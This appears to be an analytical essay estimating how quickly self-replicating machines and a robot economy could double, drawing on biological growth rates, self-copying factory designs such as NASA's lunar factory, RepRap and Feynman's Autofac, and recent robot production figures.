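### From bacteria to rats

Davidson and Hadshar's upper bound on speed is a doubling in days or weeks. To reach it, they looked for organisms complex enough to stand in for self-copying machines. Machines that made only copies of themselves would be of little use to people, so they must also be able to make everything else in a modern economy, either directly or by building other machines that do. They suggest that built-in instincts could make the machines stop copying under certain conditions and start on more complex work, or that the machines could take instructions from AI.

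Bacteria multiply fastest. *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to divide and *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium, takes ten, according to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*. Davidson and Hadshar don't use bacteria as their comparison because anything so simple may be unable to progress to building complex machines. They consider fruit flies instead, which double in days, have brains and can act on what they sense. But flies are weak, and nobody can program them, because a fly's brain, unlike a computer chip, has no code in which to write software. Rats, which double in about six weeks, are a more cautious choice because they are stronger and cleverer.

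One reader of their note thought "upper bound" was the wrong term, since the speed of a cheetah doesn't limit the speed of a robot. The reader's logic is right. A fly population that doubles in two days proves that two days is possible but doesn't rule out one day. Natural selection also favors animals that escape predators and survive winters, which takes resources away from breeding, and robots in a guarded factory could do without most of that. But robots might also need things that flies don't, so they aren't sure to match the flies' doubling time.

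### Checking the figures for flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar's fly estimate starts with one male and one female. At 29°C an egg takes seven days to become an adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies become 202 in eight days. That is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days.

This estimate counts only the first day's eggs. Ecologists include all the eggs a female lays when they calculate the intrinsic rate of increase, r, which is the growth rate of a population with unlimited food and space. If each female starts laying at age d and then produces b surviving daughters a day, and if she lives long enough that her death hardly matters,

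r·e^(rd) = b

This is the construction lag formula again, with daughters in place of machines and the time to reach adulthood in place of building time. With 50 daughters a day and seven days to adulthood, r is 0.63 a day and the population doubles in 1.1 days, slightly faster than in the simple estimate.

The inputs are optimistic, though, because one hundred eggs a day is a maximum and not every egg survives. The table shows results under less favourable assumptions.

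| Days from egg to adult | Surviving daughters per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.1 days |
| 7 | 25 | 1.3 days |
| 14 | 50 | 2.0 days |
| 10 | 12.5 | 1.9 days |
| 12 | 5 | 2.8 days |

Even with a tenth as many daughters and much slower development, fruit flies double in under three days, so the claim that they can double in days holds. Doubling in about one day requires nearly perfect conditions.

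The formula also shows that the doubling time depends more on how long flies take to mature than on how many eggs they lay. At 50 daughters a day, a female produces one every 29 minutes. If each daughter could lay eggs at once, the population would double in 20 minutes, as *E. coli* does. Because daughters take a week to mature, doubling takes more than a day. Halving the number of eggs adds only about four hours to the doubling time, while doubling the time to adulthood adds 20 hours. At this growth rate, only about one individual in 80 is an adult, and the rest are eggs, larvae and pupae. A robot industry growing in the same way would have almost all its machines under construction at any moment. The growth rate of flies therefore doesn't support estimates that rely on a short payback time and ignore building time.

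For rats, Davidson and Hadshar cite an Indian school biology textbook. The usual figure for the Norway rat is r = 0.015 a day, which gives a doubling time of 46 days, or six and a half weeks. Rats seem able to multiply faster than this. If each female had her first litter at 80 days old and then raised four daughters every 30 days, the population would double in about four weeks.

### Food, light and space

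Organisms can keep up these rates only while they have enough food and space. A single *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours. In practice, a flask of bacteria uses up its sugar within a day.

In *Exponentials and Artificial Intelligence*, Joar von Arndt (2026) objects to forecasts of very fast growth by pointing out that insects and bacteria double quickly only in unusual conditions with very large resources. He compares them with the industrialisation of China, which needed huge quantities of steel, concrete and energy, and he says that iron ore takes a month to travel by sea from Australia to Shanghai.

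A fly larva hatches on top of its food. By the lag formula, a month's delay multiplies the effective cost of an input by about 33,000 if the economy doubles every two days, but by only 1.06 if it doubles every year. Robots that multiplied as fast as flies would therefore have to make almost everything on site.

Flies also need food made by other organisms. The table separates organisms that need such food from those that live on light and simple minerals. Asimov Press gives the figure for the human cells.

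| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 10 minutes | Ready-made nutrients |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | Ready-made nutrients |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | About 2 hours | Light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Human cancer cells in a dish (HeLa cells) | 17 hours | Ready-made nutrients |
| Fastest duckweeds | 1 to 2 days | Light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
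| Fruit fly | 1 to 3 days | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| Norway rat | 6 to 7 weeks | Grain and scraps |

Yeast and fruit already contain the proteins, sugars and vitamins that a fly needs. A robot with the same advantage would receive finished motors, chips and aluminium parts and only have to assemble them, so its suppliers would have done most of the manufacturing.

Including the food supply can change the doubling time a great deal. Suppose flies live on sugar from wheat, and each grain sown yields 40 grains nine months later. With unlimited land, the wheat doubles every seven weeks. The flies can multiply faster than the wheat for a while by eating stored grain, but not in the long run. The flies and wheat together then double every seven weeks, even though the flies alone could double in one to three days.

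The first robots could have plenty of raw material, like flies in a full granary. A billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3 percent of the steel the world makes in a year. The existing steel industry could therefore supply the ten doublings it takes to go from a million robots to a billion. Suitable motors and chips would run short much sooner, because factories make them in far smaller quantities.

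Duckweeds, which are tiny floating plants, and cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, are a fairer comparison because they don't need food made by other organisms. They use sunlight to build their own sugars and proteins from carbon dioxide, water and a few minerals. They can still double in two days or less, so fast copying doesn't require ready-made food.

A rough energy calculation shows how duckweed can grow this fast. At a site with an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a plant that stores 3 percent of the light gains about 0.5 megajoules per square metre a day. Dry plant matter contains roughly 18 megajoules per kilogram, so this is about 29 grams of new dry matter per square metre a day. A mat with 80 grams of dry matter per square metre would then double in about two days. If the mat gets thicker, the plants on top shade those underneath and doubling slows,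 so duckweed has to keep spreading over open water to maintain this rate.

Binder's plastic solar film has an energy payback time of 1.2 days, compared with just under three for the duckweed mat. The film takes about three times as much energy per square metre to make as the mat contains, but it delivers nearly seven times as much energy a day. Both payback times are short because the film and the mat spread very little material over a large area. Duckweed is therefore some evidence that Binder's calculation for the film isn't absurd, although duckweed reproduces by itself and the film needs factories.

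Even duckweed has some help, because the nitrogen and phosphorus it takes up are already dissolved in the water, while miners have to dig up iron ore and smelters have to turn it into metal. Machines are slower to make mostly because the metal then passes through many more steps, each with its own equipment. The energy needed to produce the metal doesn't explain the difference. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* puts it at about 13 megajoules per kilogram for steel, less than a kilogram of dry plant matter contains.

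### What organisms can't make

An organism's growth rate measures how fast it makes more of itself. A robot economy also has to make steel, computer chips, power lines and machine tools, and no organism makes any of these.

Part of the reason is that an organism does all its manufacturing inside its body, so every process has to work in conditions that living tissue can survive. Steel melts at around 1,500°C, far above the temperature at which proteins break down. Industry can put a furnace and a chip plant in separate buildings, each with its own temperature and air. This lets it make things no cell could, but it also has to build the furnace and move parts between buildings.

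Organisms make some good engineering materials at low temperatures, including wood, silk, bone and shell. Robots made partly of such materials might reproduce faster than steel ones. They would still need motors, chips and cutting tools, or substitutes for them, so the growth rate of wood or bone alone doesn't determine how fast the robots could multiply.

In the same article, Binder accepts that biology shows copying can be much faster than in his solar design. But he points out that cyanobacteria and microalgae can't generate electricity, hold a stable shape at large scale or move energy over long distances, and concludes that "nothing algae-like could power a real economy". These extra jobs account for much of the energy his own design requires, and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) would need the same energy to do them.

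Even a bacterium doubles more slowly than its protein-making machinery could. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, has roughly 7,500 amino acids in its own proteins. In fast-growing *E. coli* it joins about 20 a second, so it makes the protein for another ribosome in a little over six minutes. If ribosomes made nothing else, they could double in just over four minutes. But the cell also needs walls, enzymes and pumps, and at a doubling time of 20 minutes only about a fifth of the protein that ribosomes make goes into more ribosomes. Robots also double more slowly when they have to build factories and power plants as well as robots.

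### How growth slows with size

Larger organisms usually multiply more slowly. Across a very wide range of species, r falls roughly as body mass to the power 0.26, so each tenfold increase in mass lengthens the doubling time by about 80 percent. Scaling from a rat of mass 0.3 kilograms that doubles in 46 days gives

doubling time in days = 46 × (mass in kg / 0.3)^0.26

The table compares this formula with how fast the organisms multiply in good conditions.

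| Organism or machine | Mass | Doubling time scaled from the rat | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | A trillionth of a gram | 11 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 1.7 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Norway rat | 0.3 kg | 46 days | 46 days |
| Person | 60 kg | 6 months | Nearly 20 years |
| African elephant | 4 tonnes | 1.5 years | About 10 years |
| Imaginary machine | 100 tonnes | 3.5 years | None |

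The formula predicts how fast organisms multiply surprisingly well from bacteria to rats, but badly for large mammals. Rats breed fast, while people and elephants have few young and spend years raising them. A prediction for people based on the rat would have been too fast by a factor of more than 30. The six months for a 60-kilogram robot and the 3.5 years for a 100-tonne machine are therefore only illustrations.

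The usual explanation is that a large animal uses less energy per kilogram than a small one, because metabolic rate rises only as about the three-quarter power of mass. A kilogram of flesh takes a similar amount of energy to grow in either animal, so the large one takes longer to grow a body of its own size. Davidson and Hadshar give a related reason to expect faster copying in small machines, which have more surface for their volume and so can take in more material per kilogram. A cube a millimetre across has a thousand times as much surface per unit of volume as a cube a metre across.

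Machines needn't follow the same rule. A power cable or conveyor belt can deliver far more energy and material to each kilogram of equipment than blood vessels deliver to each kilogram of flesh. An industry can also grow by adding separate units, while an animal has to grow as a single body. A thousand tonnes of duckweed doubles as quickly as a gram does if every plant has its own light and minerals, because each plant copies itself separately. Two steelworks can likewise expand side by side without slowing each other down, so a large economy doesn't have to double more slowly than a small one.

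Size could still matter for individual pieces of equipment. A large casting cools more slowly than a small one, and a large factory takes longer to assemble. One engineer, commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, claims that a machine shop built at a fifth of normal scale could double in about five weeks. Biology makes shrinking equipment look promising, but it doesn't show whether a lathe would still work well enough at a fifth of its normal size.

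### Fly-sized robots that merge into larger ones

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note proposed a way to combine the fast growth of small organisms with the strength of large ones. Engineers would design fly-like creatures whose total mass doubled every one to three days. Once there were enough of them, they would merge and change into large biological robots, much as a caterpillar rebuilds its tissues to become a butterfly. These robots would then build ordinary mines, factories and power plants. The reader thought this would be easier to develop than nanotechnology and would need no worldwide supply chain.

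The proposal's main attraction is that the large robots wouldn't have to reproduce. Large animals can't double every two days, but the flies would do all the multiplying, and the slow change into a larger body would happen only once. If the change took a month, it would delay the first large robots by a month without slowing the growth of the flies.

Davidson doubted that the merging could work. Metamorphosis changes one organism into another form of the same organism, and he knew of no case in which it combined millions of animals into one. He also noted that bigger and more sophisticated organisms tend to take longer to reproduce, and saw no clear reason to think that merging would avoid this. Finally, he asked how the creatures would adapt to whatever work the economy needed. Their designers might not be able to fit all the necessary behaviour into DNA, and the creatures might not be able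 to learn to take instructions from AI.

The nearest natural example is probably the slime mould. When food runs out, up to about 100,000 separate cells crawl together and form a body a few millimetres long, which moves to a better place and grows a stalk topped with spores. This shows that separate organisms can merge and take on different roles. But these organisms are single cells, and a stalk is far simpler than a limb with muscles and nerves. Flies would have to break down their own bodies and rebuild the material to a completely different plan.

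Food would be another problem. A kilogram of flies doubling every two days would reach a billion tonnes in 80 days. Flies are mostly water, so that would be about 300 million tonnes of dry matter. If they turned a tenth to a quarter of their dry food into dry body mass, they would have to eat 1.2 to 3 billion tonnes of it. The world's grain harvest is around 3 billion tonnes a year. Engineers could feed them algae or duckweed instead, but would first have to build ponds and supply them with fertiliser on an enormous scale.

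The reader acknowledged that some faults in an engineered organism would appear only after weeks or months of operation, and expected accurate computer simulations to reveal them sooner. Those simulations would have to predict how millions of cells in a living body behave as they take themselves apart and grow into something new. Without them, developers would have to wait for each trial creature to grow, merge and start work before they could correct the next design.

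## Engineering designs for factories that copy themselves

Engineers have also designed whole factories meant to copy themselves, listing the machines and their weights, but almost none have been built. The designs include furnaces and machine tools, which organisms don't need, and leave out most of the offices and consumer goods counted in a country's national accounts.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that could copy itself. He imagined it with an arm and an instruction tape, surrounded by spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up a part, checks that it is the right one and attaches it to the last. When the new machine is complete, the first one copies the tape into it and switches it on. With the tape, von Neumann could answer an old objection that such a machine would need a description of itself containing a description of that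 description, and so on forever. The machine follows the tape to build its copy and then duplicates the tape without having to describe it. However, he assumed a supply of finished parts, which a real factory would have to make or buy.

### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a 1980 NASA summer study that designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed". Paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor 120 metres across, while other robots set up the machinery and a roof of solar cells. After a year of this, mining robots would start bringing in soil. A chemical plant would use acid to extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts.

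| Subsystem | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15 to 76 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse, transport and navigation | 3 to 4 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because some equipment, such as the acid plant, would not work well if it were much smaller. It also chose a copying time of one year, then estimated the mass of machinery needed to make 100 tonnes of equipment in that time. Because the year was assumed, the evidence for how fast the factory could copy itself comes from the mass estimate. At 100 tonnes a year, the machinery would make its own mass in 0.63 years if it weighs 63 tonnes, or 1.46 years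 if it weighs 146 tonnes.

These are working years, and the study's growth table allows two calendar years for each, presumably because the solar cells are dark for half of every lunar month. The factory would therefore take about 1.3 to 2.9 calendar years to copy itself, nominally two. The low end is a little optimistic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the field by Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, puts the factory's chip-making plant at seven tonnes, which can't fit into a fabrication section weighing 0.1 tonnes.

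A factory on Earth could run through the night and use better ore than the lunar factory. At its planned power of 1.7 megawatts, the lunar factory would use about 540 megajoules to copy each kilogram of itself, roughly 40 times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. But nobody has tested whether so few machines could make everything in the design.

### Closure and imports

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a self-copying system can supply for itself. A factory that can't make ball bearings lacks closure in parts. If it can make them but has no source of chromium for the steel, it lacks closure in materials. It lacks closure in energy if its solar cells can't power the furnaces, and in information if people elsewhere have to direct the work. Freitas and Gilbreath add that the factory has to make enough of each part, fast enough.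 A plant that can make all its own parts still can't double in a year if one of them takes three years to make.

A factory that adds a machine for winding motors must also be able to make that machine's parts, which can add new parts to the list of things it must make. If each part on the list requires half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. If each requires 0.9 of a new part, the list grows to 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the list never ends. The list does end for industry as a whole, since the world's machines make all the world's machines. According to the study, nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

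Closure in materials is easier to calculate. Suppose a machine is 60 percent iron and 1 percent copper, and the chemical plant recovers 93 percent of each element. Lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron, so the iron in a kilogram of machine requires about 5 kilograms of soil. The soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so the copper requires about 750 kilograms. Replacing the copper with the same mass of aluminium, which makes up almost 7 percent of the soil, reduces the soil needed to about 5 kilograms.

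The team designed its factory around this kind of substitution. Using only 18 elements, the factory could get all its materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output, compared with almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements in the American industrial mix. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply over 90 percent of the materials. The last few percent require so much more soil that the team suggests importing them may make more sense. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90 to 96 percent closure, with the rest imported from Earth as "vitamin parts" such as microchips, bearings and precision instruments.

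NASA's team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy. After the seed landed, the Moon would in principle import nothing except instructions.

Even a small need for imports can limit growth. Suppose that a 100-tonne factory copies itself every year, but 5 percent of each copy has to come from Earth. One factory needs 5 tonnes of imports in the first year, two need 10 tonnes in the second, and 64 need 320 tonnes in the seventh. If the supplier can send only 500 tonnes a year, growth stops being exponential in the eighth year, when 128 factories would need 640 tonnes. From then on, only 100 factories can be added each year. After 20 years there are about 1,400 factories, compared with over a million if imports were unlimited.

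Cutting imports to 1 percent lets the supplier support 500 new factories a year, but the total after 20 years is still only about 6,000. If the supplier's output grows by 3 percent a year, the number of factories will eventually grow by 3 percent a year too. On Earth, the owners could sell some of their output and pay the supplier to expand, but they would still have to wait for the supplier's factories to double.

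Later lunar designs start small and work towards closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* begins with equipment that can't fully copy itself and reaches full closure over about 20 years, using 12 tonnes landed from Earth in total. The industry on the Moon would end up with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment. If all 12 tonnes had landed at the start, the equipment would have to double every 5.4 years to reach the low figure and every 1.7 years to reach the high one. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it makes its first copy.

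### RepRap, a printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap is an open-source 3D printer designed to print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. People supply the motors, electronics and metal rods, which the project calls "vitamins", and assemble the printer.

According to *Doubling time*, a page on the RepRap project's wiki, the Mendel 3D printer could print a set of its own printable parts in about 36 hours, and the smaller Mini-Mendel in about 15. Someone must then assemble the new printer, calibrate it, load it with plastic and start it printing before it counts as the next generation. With this work included, the page estimates a doubling time of one week for the Mendel and one day for a slightly improved Mini-Mendel. Both are rough guesses that assume enough volunteers and enough "vitamins", the project's name for parts the printer can't make.

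If the number of RepRap printers doubled every week, one would become more than eight billion in 33 weeks. The page includes the question of why everyone who wants a RepRap doesn't already have one. The printers could have supplied the plastic parts, but the supply of motors, electronics and volunteers didn't double every week, and neither did the number of people who wanted a printer. Because closure was low, a doubling time of a week or a day applies only to printing the plastic, the easiest part of making a RepRap.

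### Starting work before the factory is finished

A factory that takes a year to copy itself could double in less than a year if parts of the copy start work before the whole copy is complete. Freitas and Merkle compare factories that work this way with factories that wait until they are complete. A lathe, for example, could start making parts for the next factory while the rest of its own factory was still going up.

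Suppose that one factory takes a year to build another, and that the first half can start work after six months. By the end of the year, the original has built a whole new factory. The half that started early has had six months to work at half the normal rate, so it has built another quarter. The total is 2.25 factories instead of 2. If the builders divide the year into k stages, and everything they finish in one stage starts work in the next, the total after a year is

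(1 + 1/k)^k

This is the formula for compound interest at 100 percent a year, and its value approaches 2.718 as the stages get shorter. The table extends the calculation to 20 years, and its first row adds factories that need another year of installation and testing before they can build anything.

| When new equipment starts work | Growth per year | Doubling time | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
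| A year after the factory is complete | 1.62 times | 17 months | About 10,000 |
| When the factory is complete | 2 times | 12 months | 1 million |
| In two halves | 2.25 times | 10.3 months | 11 million |
| In four quarters | 2.44 times | 9.3 months | 57 million |
| Immediately, piece by piece | 2.72 times | 8.3 months | 485 million |

The last row is the same case as robots whose owners reinvest continuously, which double in 0.69 of their payback time. Putting each factory to work before it is complete can therefore shorten the doubling time by at most 31 percent. Real factories would gain less, because some equipment, such as a furnace, produces nothing until it is finished. NASA's most quoted forecast is that the lunar factory's output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten working years. That forecast is based on the case in the last row. If each factory started only when complete,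 output after ten working years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year.

The same reasoning applies to a question on the RepRap page, whether a printer should make parts for one new printer at a time or for two together. If two sets take twice as long as one, it is better to make one at a time. At one week per set, one printer then becomes four printers after two weeks, rather than three. Printing two sets together makes the number of printers grow faster only if it takes less than 1.58 times as long as printing one.

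Freitas and Merkle also plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of which had only been proposed. Among the species, copying time rises with about the fourth root of mass. They say the large machines lie close to the same trend, and suggest that an ordinary machine shop or industrial park would take months to a year to copy itself.

The line predicts copying times poorly for individual machines. For a 100-tonne factory, it gives about ten years, ten times the figure listed for NASA's design. For Freitas's 443-tonne space probe, it gives about 15 years, but he estimated 54. Differences like these look small on a chart that runs from bacteria to whales. The machines' copying times are mostly their designers' assumptions, so the chart adds little evidence that a machine shop could double within a year.

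### Smaller machines

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) arrives at a much shorter time by shrinking the machine shop. His "Autofac" is a one-metre cube weighing 50 kilograms, full of robot arms and small machine tools. It takes in steel, electronics and other supplies, and builds another Autofac in about five weeks.

| Step | Time to copy the shop |
|---|---|
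| One machinist with a full-sized shop | 12 months |
| Work day and night, four times the hours | 3 months |
| Allow for robots half as fast as people | 6 months |
| Make everything a fifth of the size | 5 weeks |

To estimate the first figure, Feynman took the price of all the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This overstates the labour, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. But machine tool makers use specialised equipment and produce in quantity, so one person making a single copy of everything could take much longer than estimated. Feynman also asked a professional machinist, who thought a year was about right, but Feynman calls this weak evidence.

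The last step, shrinking the machine, saves the most time. If one lathe is a fifth as long, wide and tall as another and its cutting tool moves at the same speed, each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the small lathe removes metal at 1/25 of the rate. But its copy contains only 1/125 as much metal, so it finishes in a fifth of the time. In general, a machine N times smaller in each dimension copies itself N times faster.

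Furnaces don't follow this rule. A furnace loses heat through its surface, and a small one has more surface for each kilogram of metal inside. Feynman guesses that it makes no sense to melt less than about a cubic metre of steel at once, enough for 100 Autofacs. The time a part takes to heat or cool is proportional to the square of its thickness. Thinner parts are therefore faster to harden and cast, but a small batch of metal is harder to keep hot.

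Electric motors also become weaker for their size as they shrink. With the same current through each square millimetre of wire, a motor a fifth as large has about 1/625 of the torque, while a lathe shrunk by the same factor needs 1/125. A small motor cools more easily and can carry more current, which makes up some of the difference, but the motors still have to be larger in proportion to the machine. Chemical reactions don't run any faster in a smaller tank, because their speed depends on temperature and concentration.

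Precision also becomes harder, because a part a fifth as large needs a tolerance a fifth as wide to fit equally well. One reader asked whether each generation would be less accurate than the last. Feynman replied that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that Autofacs could use the same methods in every generation.

Other readers thought Feynman had underestimated what a machine shop consumes. Modern shops cut steel with very hard carbide tools, while the Autofac would make its own from hardened steel. One reader objected that specialists had already rejected such substitutes as less efficient. Feynman answered that his aim was fast copying, even if it was less efficient. That justifies using expensive tools, but not slow ones. If cutting takes half the copying time and steel tools work at a third of the speed of carbide, copying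 would take ten weeks instead of five.

A reader who had worked for a company with robotic machining cells said the company had spent more than a decade trying to automate production completely. The cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but they still depended on people. Feynman expects AI to take over the work those people did, with human help for problems it can't solve.

Even if all this works, the five-week doubling time is for a machine shop that gets its steel and electricity from elsewhere. By mass, its inputs are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including the electronics. Feynman plans for the Autofacs to build their own steel mills and wind turbines, which can't shrink in the same way. If the mills, turbines and mines together weighed as much as the Autofacs they served, and took as much work per kilogram to build,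 the doubling time would rise from five weeks to ten. If they weighed ten times as much, it would be about a year.

The need for power would slow doubling further. Each Autofac uses three kilowatts continuously. Wind turbines with an energy payback time of half a year can't double on their own energy in less than about four months. To double as fast as the Autofacs, they would have to repay their energy in about seven weeks, even if all of it went into making more turbines. Feynman hoped to solve this with giant turbines, assuming that output rises with the fifth power of height, so a turbine twice as tall would produce 32 times as much. A reader corrected the exponent to about 2.4, which gives only five times as much.

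The remaining 2 percent would still come from outside. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. Each would need about a kilogram of electronics and other supplies, for a total of a million tonnes, half of it in the last five weeks. Until Autofacs or other automated factories can make those parts, the outside supply limits how many Autofacs anyone can build.

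In a comment on Part 3 of Binder's series, Feynman answers the objection that tiny machines make only tiny goods. The small machines would spend most of their time copying themselves and would build larger machines only at the end, to make goods of normal size. The larger machines take longer to build, but this delay occurs once rather than at every doubling.

### Nanotechnology and physical limits

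The argument from size leads towards nanotechnology, in which machines would build with individual molecules. Nobody has made such a machine. Freitas and Merkle use a copying time of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At that rate, a millionfold expansion would take 20 doublings, or 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), not the 200,000 seconds they give. For an assembler they designed, they claim only that it would copy itself at least ten times faster than ordinary industrial machinery.

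A machine that ran on its own solar power could hardly copy itself in 1,000 seconds. A square metre of solar film delivering 40 watts supplies 0.04 megajoules in that time. If new equipment takes as much energy per kilogram to make as Binder's plastic solar film, this is enough to make about one gram of it. The film itself weighs 100 grams per square metre, and a single light-absorbing layer in it weighs about two grams. Molecular machines might copy themselves that quickly if something else supplied the power and ready-made chemicals, but their growth would depend on how fast those supplies could grow.

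In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder looks for limits that would apply to any technology. Chemistry sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn raw materials into finished ones, such as the energy to strip the oxygen from iron ore. For most materials this minimum is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of work have barely reduced that ratio.

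The table shows how his solar design would perform if making every material took only the minimum energy. The doubling times include processing delays but leave out the factories.

| Design | Energy payback, current processes | Energy payback, chemical minimum | Doubling time, current processes | Doubling time, chemical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days | 2.3 days | 0.9 days |
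| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days | 4.7 days | 1.9 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days | 9.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days | 8.7 days | 3.7 days |

Perfectly efficient chemical processes would cut the doubling time by a little over half. The energy used to build factories matters about as much. With current processes, counting the energy and time needed to build the factories raises the last design's doubling time from 8.7 days to 16. Even if materials and parts were delayed by 12 days at every step of the supply chain, all four designs would double within about a month.

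Nanotechnology would have to obey the same physics. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a battery can store, and a power line needs enough metal to carry its current without losing too much energy as heat. For a fixed voltage and percentage loss, a line twice as long needs twice the cross-sectional area, and so four times as much metal. Binder concludes that molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double.

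If they could do everything on site, the thickness of the solar panels would become the main limit, and he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days. He has no similar calculation for robots, vehicles or computer chips, which have longer supply chains and so could take longer to double than the power supply.

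## Recorded growth of robot production and falling costs

The number of real robots grows far more slowly than it would under any of these designs. The six-year doubling that Davidson and Hadshar report is for industrial robots, mostly arms bolted to a factory floor. Newer counts show slightly slower growth. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the stock grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. At that rate, the next doubling would take eight years.

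DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the federation's more exact totals of 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. The stock rose by only about 420,000, so owners must have retired around 180,000 robots, or 4 percent of what they had. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 a year in 2029. If retirements stay at 4 percent, the stock would be about 7 million that year.

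Demand, more than manufacturing capacity, seems to set this pace. Installations in 2025 rose by 20 percent in China and fell by 19 percent in Japan, which is home to several of the largest robot makers. In the third quarter of 2026, American and Canadian companies overall ordered 24.8 percent more robots than a year earlier, but those in food and consumer goods ordered 23.7 percent fewer, according to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026).

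Other kinds of robot are spreading faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates yearly production of five types and how quickly it doubled between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
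| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years if each type of robot is given equal weight. Counting every robot equally gives nearly the same answer, because vacuum cleaners and drones make up almost 99 percent of the total. Neither average is very informative about machines that could build other machines.

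### Humanoid robots in 2026

Research firms' counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from just over 13,000 by Omdia (Fortune, 2026) to about 18,000 by IDC (CGTN, 2026). Epoch's figure matches the 16,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 for the first half of 2026 and forecast more than 50,000 for the year, which would be triple its 2025 count, or a doubling about every seven months. By the end of September the 2026 count had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

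The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide in the same months, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The industry body may be using a broader definition of a humanoid. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 for all of 2026 and half a million in 2030, which would mean that production doubles only every 16 months over that period.

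Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. That works out to about 4,000 humanoids for factories and warehouses in six months. ITHome reports that most of this use was still at the trial stage in the autumn. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70 percent, which could be consistent with Counterpoint's figures if "commercial" includes shops and theme parks.

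The growth of humanoid production is therefore weak evidence about how fast useful robots would spread. The slow growth of robot arms also doesn't limit how fast robots could spread under full automation, because those arms can do only a few jobs.

The record shows where growth would start. Factories have shipped roughly 54,000 humanoids since the beginning of 2025, and reaching a billion from there would take about 14 doublings. It would take fewer than eight from 5 million, the number of industrial robots that exist. At one doubling a year, starting from the humanoid figure would therefore take more than six years longer.

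### How fast production could respond to demand

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assume that people still run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. They first look at industries where war suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which yearly production grew in each industry and the doubling time this implies.

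| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
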